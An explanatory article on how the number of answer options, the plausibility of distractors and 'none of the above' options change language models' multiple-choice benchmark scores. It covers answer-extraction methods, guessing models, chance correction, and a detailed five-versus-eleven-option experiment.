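# Number of Options, Distractors and "None of the Above" in Multiple-Choice Tests of Language Models

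## How multiple-choice tests of language models work

A language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers and independent testers compare models by giving them the same sets of questions, called benchmarks. Many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, in which the model picks one answer from a short list. The model's score, called its accuracy, is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

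Multiple-choice tests became popular because they are easy to mark. A program only has to check whether the model's letter matches the correct one, whereas judging a free-form answer is difficult and subjective even for people, as *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) points out. However, accuracy depends on the answer options as well as on the model. It can change with the number of wrong answers, how plausible they are, and whether "none of the above" is included.

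### The parts of a question

*GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, includes a worked example from genetics. In it, one person in every 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive allele, a gene variant that does harm only in people who inherit two copies. What proportion of the population carries the allele but should not develop the cancer? The four answers to choose from are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400.

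The question text is the stem, and each of the four answers is an option. The right option, the key, is 38/400. (If the allele makes up a fraction q of all copies of the gene, then q² of the population is ill. That share is 1/400, so q is 1/20, and 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 of the population has exactly one copy.) The wrong options are distractors, and these look far from random. The distractor 1/400 is the share of people who are ill, 20/400 is the frequency of the allele, and 19/400 is the result of forgetting to multiply by two.

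The same question appears in Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* with eight options: the original four plus 2/400, 1/200, 40/400 and 50/400. Since 2/400 and 1/200 are equal, a reader who notices this can rule out both without knowing any genetics.

NOTA stands for "none of the above" or an equivalent such as "something else". If a test-writer adds NOTA and keeps the correct answer, 38/400, NOTA is wrong and is called NOTA-as-distractor. If the test-writer adds NOTA and removes 38/400, NOTA is correct and is called NOTA-as-key. The chance level is the accuracy expected from picking uniformly at random. With N options it is 1/N, which is 25% for four options, 12.5% for eight and 10% for ten.

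### Three benchmarks

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and social sciences, with four options per question. GPQA, a "Google-proof" benchmark, has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, also with four options each. According to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, PhD-level experts score 65% on GPQA, while skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. Testers mostly use GPQA's Diamond subset, which the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

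MMLU-Pro is a successor to MMLU, on which the leading models were all scoring 86% to 87% by the middle of 2024. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, suspected that having only three distractors made shortcuts too easy. They removed questions that most of a panel of small models could answer, added harder ones, and used GPT-4-Turbo to expand the options from four to as many as ten. Of the 12,032 questions, 83% have ten options and the average is 9.47, so random guessing would score a little above 10%. Scores fell by 16% to 33% compared with MMLU. The totals don't show how much of that fall comes from the added options, because the questions changed at the same time.

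### From output to letter

A language model produces text, so the tester needs a rule for turning the output into a letter, and the choice of rule can affect the results more than it should.

One way to test a model is to read its answer from the probabilities it assigns, without having it write anything. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The tester ends the prompt where the answer should begin, compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, tested 189 models this way on 31,554 questions with two to ten options. Because the method gives a probability for every option, it also shows which distractors the model rated as likely. They estimate that this roughly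 doubles what each question reveals about a model's ability, compared with recording only right or wrong.

The method returns a letter whatever the model was about to write. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives two examples. A reply that would have begun "I believe the answer is A" does not have an option letter as its first token, and a reply that would have read "A possible answer could be C" is counted as A rather than C. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked for a forecast, as one of five numbers, of how many readers in a hundred would answer it correctly. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most likely next token for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer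 the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about one in a quadrillion. The scoring rule still compared their probabilities and produced a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at telling which questions a reader would get right.

An ordinary exam prompt is much more likely than that one to get a letter as the answer. Fei and colleagues worded their prompt to elicit a letter, and only 0.56% of the probability across their 189 models fell on anything else.

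The other approach is to let the model write a reply and then extract its answer from the text. Artificial Analysis asks the model to end with a line containing "Answer:" and a letter. A program looks for that pattern, tries eight looser ones if there is no match, and takes the last match because models sometimes correct themselves partway through. Other testers give the reply to a second model and ask it which letter the first one chose, as in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026).

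In models of 2024, first-token readings and written answers often gave different results. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token readings differed greatly from what chat-trained models went on to write. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that where the two disagreed, the written answer was more robust to changes in the question. The written answer is also the more natural one to count as the model's, since it is what a user would see.

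Searching a model's text for its answer can also distort scores. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained further on mathematics. When scored by a program that accepted only a letter inside a typeset box, the training appeared to raise accuracy on 500 science questions by 30.6 points. With a program that also accepted plain sentences, the gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points, because the original model had been denied credit for answers like "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, accepting plain sentences removed 82% of the reported multiple-choice gain, but it removed almost none for a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, so there is no standard correction. The scoring method can even reverse the order of two models. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B scores above Qwen-3-32B on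 MMLU when pattern-matching extracts the answers, but below it when humans read them.

### Reasoning first, or answering at once

A model can work through a problem in writing, which researchers call chain-of-thought, if the test searches its response for the answer rather than reading the probabilities of the first token. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's result on MMLU-Pro by 19% but tended to lower results on MMLU, where most questions call for recall.

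Later models show the same unevenness in a milder form. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.86% on GPQA Diamond with its extended "thinking" mode and 79.55% without; on MMLU-Pro the two figures are 87.26% and 85.59%. (The prompts ask for step-by-step work in either mode, so this compares more reasoning with less.)

### When no letter turns up

Some replies match none of the patterns used to extract answers. Lyu counts them as wrong. So does *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, because a model could otherwise raise its accuracy by declining to answer hard questions. Wang, Ma and their co-workers draw an option at random instead. A third option is to drop unreadable replies from the total, but this can badly distort the score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a case in which only about one reply in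 500 was readable and every readable reply was right, so accuracy was 100.0% over the readable replies and 0.2% over all of them.

Unreadable replies affect comparisons between short and long lists of options. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern-matching failed to find an answer in 2.6% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3's replies on MMLU and 16.1% on MMLU-Pro. For Gemma-3-27B the shares were 0.1% and 1.3%, so the problem is largely one of particular models. If a tester counts these replies as wrong, part of the recorded fall in scores between the two exams comes from the program's failure to find the letter. If the tester instead picks an option at random for each one, an unreadable reply earns on average a quarter of a mark with four options and a tenth with ten.

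A model's score also depends on how refusals are counted. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined many questions that touched on biology or computer security, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the company passed those questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. With Opus 4.8 answering them, the score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18%. When refusals were counted as failures, it was 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

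### Where scores stand

The best models score close to the maximum on these exams. The most recent MMLU figure comes from CodeSOTA, a leaderboard site, and is best treated as approximate. The other two figures come from firms that run the tests themselves.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Highest score | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 92.4% (GPT-5.2) | CodeSOTA, February 2026 |
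| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 25% | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 |
| MMLU-Pro | up to 10 | just over 10% | 92.38% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Vals AI, September 2026 |

GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading models. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 95.3%, by two questions. The research group Epoch AI put the standard error of its own GPQA scores for somewhat older models at 2 to 3 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) declared the test saturated on 4 September and removed it from its main index.

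MMLU-Pro has sixty times as many questions, so its scale is finer. For scores near 92%, the sampling error is about a quarter of a point, so Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 0.8 points over Claude Opus 5 is probably more than noise. The lead is still small, and the top twenty models on Vals AI's list are within about four points of one another. Vals AI has stopped running new models on either exam. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its index in January 2026, and none of the nine tests now in that index is multiple-choice.

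The exams still distinguish well between weaker models. GPQA Diamond scores on Vals AI's list range from 95% down to 27%, which is barely above chance. Artificial Analysis still uses four-option questions to compare models across 16 languages.

### Changing the list and leaving the question alone

A test-writer can alter the genetics problem in three ways without changing its stem. The first is to add distractors, as in the eight-option version. The second is to replace distractors. Replacing 19/400 with 390/400 keeps the number of options at four but removes the answer people get if they forget to multiply by two. The third is to add NOTA, with or without the right answer among the other options.

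Adding options or "none of the above" doesn't change the genetics problem itself. Someone who can do the calculation reaches 38/400 before looking at the list, and will find it among eight options as easily as among four. If it is missing, the same person chooses "none of the above". Someone who has no idea guesses, and does worse with eight options than with four, but a tester can calculate that loss and allow for it. So if a score measured only knowledge, it should hardly change after this adjustment. A larger change suggests that something else is contributing, such as skill at elimination or position bias, which is a tendency to choose an option for its place or letter. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* documented position bias in GPT-4 and other models of its time.

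The argument doesn't adequately consider people with partial knowledge. Suppose someone remembers to multiply 1/20 by 19/20 but is unsure about the factor of two. They have to guess between two options if 19/400 is listed, but the answer is obvious if it isn't. Their score therefore depends on the distractors, even though it still comes from partial knowledge.

The argument also applies only when the stem is self-contained, meaning that it can be answered without seeing the options. In another of the worked examples for MMLU-Pro, the model must pick which of the listed processes is not a way to form recombinant DNA. It cannot work out the answer before reading the options, and each added option is another fact it has to know. The most informative experiments therefore use self-contained stems and make a paired comparison, testing the same models on the same questions under two conditions.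 They also have to keep the rule for reading the model's answer fixed, because changing that rule alone accounted for 20 points in Lyu's example.

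## What guessing alone predicts when options are added

Adding options makes a lucky guess less likely, so a tester needs to know how much this alone would lower the score before interpreting a drop. The simplest way to calculate this is the know-or-guess model, which assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks an option at random.

Suppose a language model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and gets all of those right. On the rest, a share of 1 − k, it picks one of the N options at random and is right one time in N. Its expected accuracy, A, is

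A = k + (1 − k)/N

If a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random, it should also get a quarter of the other 40% right, for a total of 70%.

| Options | Knows nothing | Knows 60% | Knows 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0% | 70.0% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 64.0% | 91.0% |
| 11 | 9.1% | 63.6% | 90.9% |

Going from five options to eleven lowers a model's expected score by (1 − k) × (1/5 − 1/11), which is 10.9 points multiplied by the share of answers the model doesn't know. The largest expected loss is therefore 10.9 points, for a model that knows none of the answers. A model that knows 60% of them loses 4.4 points, and one that knows 90% loses 1.1. On a short test, the measured fall can exceed 10.9 points by chance. For a pure guesser on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the fall would be about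 3.5 points. A fall of 25 points on such a test would need another explanation.

Blind guessing can't change which of two models scores higher on average. If one model can answer a share k₁ of the questions without guessing and the other a smaller share k₂, the expected gap between their scores with N options is (k₁ − k₂)(1 − 1/N). This gap is positive whenever there is more than one option, and it widens slightly as options are added. If the shares differ by 10 points, the expected scores differ by 8 points with five options and 9.1 points with eleven.

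### Correcting for chance

Solving the same equation for k gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

k = (A − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N)

Random guessing scores 0 on this scale and a perfect result scores 1. A raw score of 70% with four options and one of 64% with ten both become 0.6. In principle, the correction therefore makes tests with different numbers of options comparable, but this depends on some strong assumptions.

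Predicting scores from guessing alone assumes that a model that can answer a question without guessing will do so as reliably with eleven options as with five. It also assumes that the model's guesses are no better or worse than chance. The guesses don't have to be spread evenly over the letters. In the statistical model that Fei and colleagues fitted to their results, each language model falls back on its own preferred positions when a question is too hard for it. A language model that always guessed A would still be right one time in N on N-option questions, as long as the test-writer had spread the correct answers evenly. Bayram (2026), in *Turkish MMLU Pro*, shuffled the options of 12,000 ten-option questions, and each letter ended up as the correct answer between 1,131 and 1,273 times, so choosing the same letter throughout would score between 9.4% and 10.6%.

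False beliefs are more of a problem. When a model has a false belief about a question and the matching wrong answer is among the options, it scores zero on that question, where a guesser would sometimes be right. If this happens on a share m of the questions, the chance-corrected score is too low by m/(N − 1). With m at 20%, the error is 5 points with five options and 2 points with eleven, so the corrected score would rise slightly as options were added, even with no change in the model's knowledge.

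### How well the prediction holds

The know-or-guess model sometimes predicts the effect of adding an option very well. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* reports a listening test in which people were given the same 150 questions with four options and with five. The average score was 57% with four options, from which the model predicts 54.1% with five. The observed average was 54%.

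Language models' scores can fall much further than guessing alone predicts. In September 2026, Bayram tested GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, on 981 Turkish exam questions, first with their original five options and then with five more borrowed from other questions in the same subject. The model scored 93.7% with five options and 83.1% with ten. Bayram calculated that guessing alone would have reduced the score only to 92.9%, so it accounts for about 0.8 of the 10.6 points lost. The total loss is slightly more than the 10 points that a model with no knowledge would be expected to lose. The result doesn't isolate the effect of a longer list, because some of the borrowed options may also have been correct and the order of the options changed.

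Scores also fell by more than guessing alone predicts in an experiment with longer lists. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked language models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake in a list of otherwise correct Korean sentences. The same 30 faulty sentences appeared in lists of 4 to 100, with 1,000 random draws of the other sentences for each. If the models either knew the answer or guessed at random, their chance-corrected scores would be the same at every length. With the harder set of distractors, Gemini 3 Pro's corrected score fell from 98.4% with four options to 85.6% with a hundred. The score of EXAONE-4.0-32B, a model specialised in Korean, fell from 74.9% to 13.1%.

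### Guessing with partial knowledge

The know-or-guess model leaves out the test-taker who doesn't know the answer but can rule out some distractors. Suppose a language model rules out each distractor with probability e, independently of the others, never rules out the key, and then picks at random from the remaining options.

Picking at random from the remaining options is the same as shuffling the whole list and taking the first option not ruled out. The key is equally likely to be in any of the N places. If it comes first, the model is certain to choose it. If it comes second, the model chooses it only if it has ruled out the one distractor ahead of it, which has probability e. If it comes third, the model must have ruled out two, with probability e², and so on. The chance of success is therefore

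(1 + e + e² + … + e^(N−1))/N = (1 − e^N)/(N(1 − e))

When e is zero, this is 1/N, as in blind guessing. When e is 0.5, it is 38.8% with five options and 18.2% with eleven. That fall of 20.6 points is almost double the fall under blind guessing. On average, half of the distractors remain, so the model chooses among about three candidates when there are five options and about six when there are eleven. The largest possible fall between five and eleven options is about 26 points, when e is close to 0.75. A model that can rule out nearly every distractor loses less, because it also rules out most of the added ones.

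Adding options lowers a model's score less if it knows some of the answers outright, as most models do. A model that knows 60% of the answers, and independently has a 50% chance of ruling out each distractor on the remaining questions, would score 75.5% with five options and 67.3% with eleven. That loss of 8.2 points is nearly twice the 4.4 points it would lose if it guessed blindly on those questions.

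Partial knowledge also distorts scores that are corrected for chance. A model that knows no answers outright but has an independent 50% chance of ruling out each distractor gets a corrected score of 23% with five options and 10% with eleven, although its knowledge is the same in both cases. Because models can differ in how well they eliminate distractors as well as in how many answers they know, their ranking can change as options are added.

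There is some evidence of this in people. The authors of *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) gave psychology students four-option tests in one semester and three-option tests in the next, with more than half of the questions otherwise identical. The students with three options did significantly better even after correction for chance. (They were different students, so a stronger class could also explain some of this.)

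The Korean results allow a rough check of the formula on language models, because finding the one faulty sentence largely means ruling out the others. HyperCLOVAX-Think scored 92.6% with four options. If it worked purely by elimination, its e would be about 0.95, and the formula would predict 19% with a hundred options, close to the 21% it scored. The match is partly luck, since on the long lists this model chose one of the first ten sentences far more often than elimination would explain. The same calculation predicts 13% for A.X-4.0, which scored 57%. A.X-4.0 presumably recognised some mistakes immediately, however long the list was, and struggled with others, so a single value of e can't describe its performance.

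The formula also assumes that the added distractors are as easy to rule out as the original ones. Without that assumption, there is no useful limit on how far accuracy can fall. A model that can rule out all four original distractors but none of six new ones goes from always being right to guessing among seven options, with a one-in-seven chance of success.

### Why human exams often need only three options

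Test designers have studied the best number of options for decades, and much of their research favours fewer than the four or five that most exams use. In 1964, the psychologist Amos Tversky argued mathematically for three. *A Method for Converting 4-Option Multiple-Choice Items* (Wolkowitz, Foley and Zurn, 2023) summarises his result as an optimum of 2.718 options under certain conditions, or three in whole numbers.

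The argument depends on a fixed total number of options. Suppose people have time to read only 60 options. The test could have 30 questions with two options, 20 with three, 15 with four or 12 with five. Twenty three-option questions allow 3²⁰ different sets of answers, or about 3.5 billion. The two-option and four-option tests each allow about 1.1 billion, and the five-option test about 0.24 billion. A test with more possible sets of answers can distinguish more finely between the people who take it. *Increasing returns and the efficient organization of information* (Mandler, 2020) reaches a similar result for questionnaires, where three answers per question are often the most efficient if reading time is proportional to the number of answers.

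In practice, reading time isn't quite proportional to the number of options. Budescu and Nevo, in *Optimal Number of Options*, point out that all the models for finding the best number, including one by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, had been based on the assumption that it was. Al-lawama and Kumwenda (2023), in *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, randomly assigned medical students to five-option or three-option versions of the same 50 questions. The 53 who finished took an average of 55 seconds per question with five options and 40 seconds with three, whereas proportionality would give 33. In the listening test, a fifth option added only about 2 seconds and made the questions better at separating strong test-takers from weak ones, so the developers kept it.

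This reason for preferring short lists mostly disappears for language models. Bayram's estimated cost of running GPT-6 Astra was $7.16 for 6,200 five-option questions and $19.33 for 12,000 ten-option questions, or 0.12 and 0.16 cents per question. The scarce resource is good questions, which have to come from experts for a test like GPQA.

If the number of questions is fixed, adding options makes the estimate of k more precise under blind guessing, because less of the score is luck. For a model that knows 60% of the answers, going from four options to ten improves precision as much as adding 31% more four-option questions would. The change is equivalent to adding 71% more questions for a model that knows only 20%, and 22% more for one that knows 90%. A human exam could gain more precision by using the extra reading time for more questions, since two and a half four-option questions have ten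 options in total.

The larger gain for weaker models matches what Lord found for people. Lord (1976), in *Optimal Number of Choices Per Item*, compared four ways of calculating the best number of options. His later simulation kept the total number of options fixed while varying the number per question. According to Abad, Olea and Ponsoda, in *Analysis of the optimum number alternatives from the Item Response Theory*, many questions with few options measured people of high ability more precisely, while fewer questions with more options worked better for people of low ability. *Advances in Item Design* summarizes Lord's view as two options for high achievers and four or five for low achievers. This reasoning should apply to language models too, since it depends on how often a test-taker has to guess. It gives little reason to expect that more options will help separate models that can already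 answer nearly every question without guessing, unless the new distractors lead them to wrong answers.

### The shortage of good distractors

The most influential case for three options is a 2005 meta-analysis by the educational researcher Michael Rodriguez, which pooled the results of 27 published articles. Rodriguez (2014) summarised the findings: going from four or five options to three had, on average, little or no effect on the difficulty of questions, their ability to separate strong students from weak ones, or the reliability of the scores. Since people can answer more three-option questions in the same time, he argued that a test could cover more of the subject without losing quality.

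Part of the explanation is that test-takers often ignore the fourth and fifth options. Researchers commonly call a distractor non-functioning if fewer than 5% of test-takers choose it. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, only 13.8% of the questions, all written by teaching staff, had three functioning distractors, and just over 70% had one or two. Al-lawama and Kumwenda found that 56% of the distractors in their five-option test were non-functioning. Removing two distractors that hardly anyone chooses should have little effect on scores, and the average was only slightly higher with three options (75%) than with five (73%). The know-or-guess model predicts 77.5% with three.

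Wolkowitz and colleagues point out that the 5% threshold exaggerates the problem on easy questions. If 86% of people answer correctly, three distractors share the remaining 14%, so at least one must fall below 5% however well the test-writer chose it. When a language model scores above 90% on a ten-option test, nine distractors share less than 10%, so most of them must fall below the threshold.

Good distractors are just as hard to write when the test-taker is a language model. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes Rodriguez's view that in most cases "only three are feasible", counting the key, and a ten-option benchmark needs nine distractors for every question. However, the finding that extra options make little difference may not apply to language models. The meta-analysis covered reductions from four or five options to three,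 not tests with ten, and its subjects were people, who may ignore options that a language model would choose. In Bayram's experiment, GPT-6 Astra got 115 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and on 102 of them it chose a borrowed option.

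## The experiment comparing five options with eleven

In Bayram's comparison, some of the borrowed options may have been correct. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in a 2024 experiment by using questions with exact answers. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, they gave five language models the same 600 problems with five options, with eleven, and with none. They also graded the models' written working, which helps to distinguish a model that couldn't solve a problem from one that solved it but chose the wrong option.

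### The problems and the models

Half of the problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, and half from bAbI, a collection of very short stories that test simple deduction. In one story, Mary goes to the garden and then to the bedroom, where she puts down some milk. The question is where the milk was before the bedroom, and the answer is the garden. Each bAbI problem depends on three facts from the story, and Song and colleagues added two irrelevant ones to make it harder. All the stems are self-contained.

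The experiment tested five models. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The other three, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, are small open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each version of a problem once, between late October and early December 2024. The prompts contained no worked examples.

### Building the lists

Every list of options ended with "something else". For the arithmetic problems, the researchers made some distractors by changing the right answer by 5%, some by changing it by 20%, and some by combining numbers from the problem with randomly chosen operations. Not counting "something else", a five-option list had three distractors, one of each kind, and an eleven-option list had nine, three of each kind.

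One problem describes a rink with 75 cars: 12 are red, there are two fewer green cars than red ones and three times as many blue cars as green ones, and the rest are yellow, which makes 23 yellow cars. The distractors included 24.15, 27.6 and 1,350, which matches 75 × 12 × 3 ÷ 2. (The paper prints these options under a different problem, but GPT-4o's reply shows that they belong to this one.) A rink can't have 24.15 yellow cars, and 1,350 is more than the total, so if 23 is among the options, a model could pick it out without doing any arithmetic. Fractional distractors were probably common, because a number 5% away from a whole number is itself whole only if the original is a multiple of 20.

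In the five-option lists for the bAbI stories, the distractors were other places from a fixed set: kitchen, bedroom, garden, bathroom, hallway and office. That set is too small for eleven options, so the researchers added "beds", "baths", "table", "desk" and "livingroom". A model that considers only the original six places has just one or two more distractors to rule out than before. The longer lists therefore added less difficulty than one would expect from eleven options.

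The researchers also varied how often "something else" was correct. It was never correct in one version and always correct in another, where they had replaced the right answer with another wrong one. In a third version, every option on the list was equally likely to be correct, so "something else" was correct for 60 of the 300 problems in each set with five options, but for only about 27 in each set with eleven.

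### Scores with five and eleven options

The table shows each model's final-selection accuracy, the percentage of questions it answered correctly, regardless of whether its reasoning was correct. The first number in each cell is for five options and the second is for eleven.

| Model | Problems | Correct answer anywhere | "Something else" never correct | "Something else" always correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
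| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 89.5 → 90.7 | 91.3 → 91.7 | 97.7 → 95.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 69.7 → 66.3 | 83.7 → 71.7 | 16.7 → 11.3 |
| Gemma 7B | GSM8K | 54.3 → 42.3 | 67.3 → 45.7 | 2.0 → 4.3 |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 66.7 → 61.7 | 77.3 → 74.3 | 19.0 → 14.0 |
| Llama 1B | GSM8K | 11.7 → 8.3 | 10.7 → 7.0 | 5.3 → 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | bAbI | 79.0 → 74.3 | 80.0 → 77.0 | 83.7 → 76.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | bAbI | 30.0 → 37.7 | 38.3 → 36.7 | 10.7 → 2.7 |
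| Gemma 7B | bAbI | 39.3 → 22.7 | 49.7 → 23.7 | 0.0 → 5.3 |
| Llama 8B | bAbI | 59.0 → 58.0 | 69.7 → 63.7 | 21.0 → 15.0 |
| Llama 1B | bAbI | 20.7 → 8.3 | 14.3 → 7.3 | 23.7 → 2.3 |

The eleven-option scores come from subtracting the published differences from the five-option scores. They match the scores in the paper's appendix except for GPT-4o in the "anywhere" column, where the appendix has 91.7% for GSM8K and 64.3% for bAbI. The 64.3% is probably a misprint, because GPT-4o scored 77.0% and 76.0% on the other two eleven-option versions of bAbI and should score about the same on a mixture of the two.

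The version in which "something else" is never correct gives the fairest comparison of list lengths, because the right answer is always listed. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored almost the same with eleven options as with five, and Llama 8B lost 3 points. GPT-3.5 lost 12 points and fell behind Llama 8B, and Gemma lost almost 22.

Guessing alone can't explain the larger drops in score. The next table compares the drops in this version with those the know-or-guess model predicts from each five-option score. It leaves out Llama 1B, which scored below chance.

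| Model | GSM8K: predicted fall | GSM8K: actual fall | bAbI: predicted fall | bAbI: actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | −0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.5 | 21.7 | 6.9 | 26.0 |
| Llama 8B | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

The prediction works well for GPT-4o and Llama 8B. Gemma lost about four or five times as much as predicted, and both of its losses were about double the 10.9 points expected from a model with no knowledge. GPT-3.5 also lost far more than predicted on GSM8K, but less than predicted on bAbI.

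The prediction assumes that a guesser considers every option, including "something else". A guesser who ignored that option would choose among four or ten numbers, which raises the predicted falls on GSM8K to 3.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 6.5 for Gemma. The actual falls are still more than three times as large.

With 300 questions, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 2.3 points, so small differences in these tables could easily be due to chance. Using paired tests, Song and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between five and eleven options on GSM8K for GPT-4o or either Llama model.

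The "anywhere" column is harder to interpret because lengthening the list also makes "something else" correct less often, which helps any model that tends to avoid that answer. GPT-3.5 improved on bAbI, from 30.0% to 37.7%. Judging by its five-option scores in the other two columns, the drop in how often "something else" was correct would add about 3 points. The rest of the gain may be chance, since GPT-3.5 didn't improve in either of the other versions and its written working got worse in this one.

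### Right working, wrong choice

Three students, trained by the paper's first author, checked the reasoning in the models' replies. Reasoning accuracy is the percentage of questions for which they judged every step correct. The next table shows this alongside final-selection accuracy for GSM8K, again with "something else" never correct. It also includes each model's score when it had to give a short answer without seeing any options.

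| Model | Short answer | Final selection, 5 options | Final selection, 11 options | Reasoning, 5 options | Reasoning, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6 | 83.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7 | 67.3 | 45.7 | 60.7 | 55.7 |
| Llama 8B | 75.3 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| Llama 1B | 48.0 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 46.3 | 45.7 |

With eleven options instead of five, GPT-3.5's accuracy in arithmetic reasoning fell by less than 2 points while its final-selection accuracy fell by 12, so most of the loss wasn't due to worse reasoning. With eleven options, its reasoning was correct on 79.0% of the problems but its final answer was correct on only 71.7%. It therefore reasoned correctly but gave a wrong final answer on at least 7% of the problems. For Gemma, that share was at least 10%.

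With five options, Gemma's final answers were right more often than its working, so on at least 7% of the problems it chose the right answer after making a mistake. At least some of its correct answers were therefore lucky or helped by the options, and Gemma could lose them when the list grew.

On bAbI, the longer list of options seems to have affected Gemma's reasoning as well as its final selection. Its reasoning accuracy fell from 45.3% to 25.7%, almost as much as its final-selection accuracy. The options can affect the reasoning because they are in the prompt when the model starts to write. The other models' reasoning accuracy changed by less than 6 points in either direction, and GPT-4o's rose from 81.7% to 86.0%.

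### When "something else" is correct

GPT-3.5 scored 83.7% on the five-option GSM8K problems when the right answer was on the list. When the correct option was always "something else", it scored 16.7%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Llama 8B scored 19.0% and Gemma 2.0%. The problems were the same, and the models had mostly solved them. GPT-3.5's working was correct on 80.0% of them, so on at least 63% it worked out the right answer but didn't choose "something else".

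The models often chose the number closest to the one they had calculated. The 5% distractors made this easy because one was usually close to the right answer. Newer models sometimes do the same. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, asked GPT-5-mini for the sum of an infinite series. It calculated 1.58198 and chose 1.581. After they removed that option and told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct, it calculated the same value and chose 1.618 as the closest. GPT-5-mini usually did abstain, 87% of the time on problems it had solved consistently.

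GPT-4o didn't have this difficulty on GSM8K, where it scored 97.7% when "something else" was always correct, compared with 92.0% on short-answer questions. Its working was correct on only 92.7% of the problems, so the higher score didn't come from better arithmetic. A model that makes a mistake will usually get a number that isn't on the list, so it chooses "something else" and is marked correct.

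This effect was much larger on bAbI. GPT-4o correctly chose "something else" on 83.7% of the five-option problems, but its working was correct on only 41.8%, so on at least 41.9% of the problems it chose the right option despite an error in its working. A model can score high on questions where NOTA is the key because it worked out that the right answer is missing, or just because it didn't reach an answer that matched a listed option.

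The wording of the last option matters too. Song and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on GPT-3.5 with "none of the above" in place of "something else". When this option was always correct, the score rose from 16.7% to 32.3% with five options, but only from 11.3% to 12.0% with eleven. When the right answer was on the list, the new wording changed the score by 2 points or less. They tested the change on only one model, so it isn't clear how well the result applies to others.

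### Where the replies went wrong

The researchers also sorted the replies that had a wrong final answer, wrong working or both. Their percentages cover three models on five-option lists where the correct answer could be in any position.

Most of GPT-4o's faulty replies weren't caused by the format. About 40%, the largest group, contained an ordinary error in reasoning or calculation that led to a wrong answer. In another 11%, GPT-4o made an error in its reasoning or calculation but chose "something else", which happened to be correct.

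Gemma's failures were more varied. In about 47% of its faulty replies, both the working and the chosen option were wrong. In about 29%, the working was right but Gemma failed to choose "something else". Llama 8B did this in about 14% of its faulty replies. Some of these replies repeated the calculation several times to try to reach one of the listed numbers.

In about 9% of its faulty replies, Llama 8B solved the problem but then chose the wrong option, for example because of a mistake with decimals or units. In roughly another 10%, it stopped partway through the working. A benchmark that records only the chosen letter counts these as the same error, although a model that stops too early needs a different remedy from one that can't do the arithmetic.

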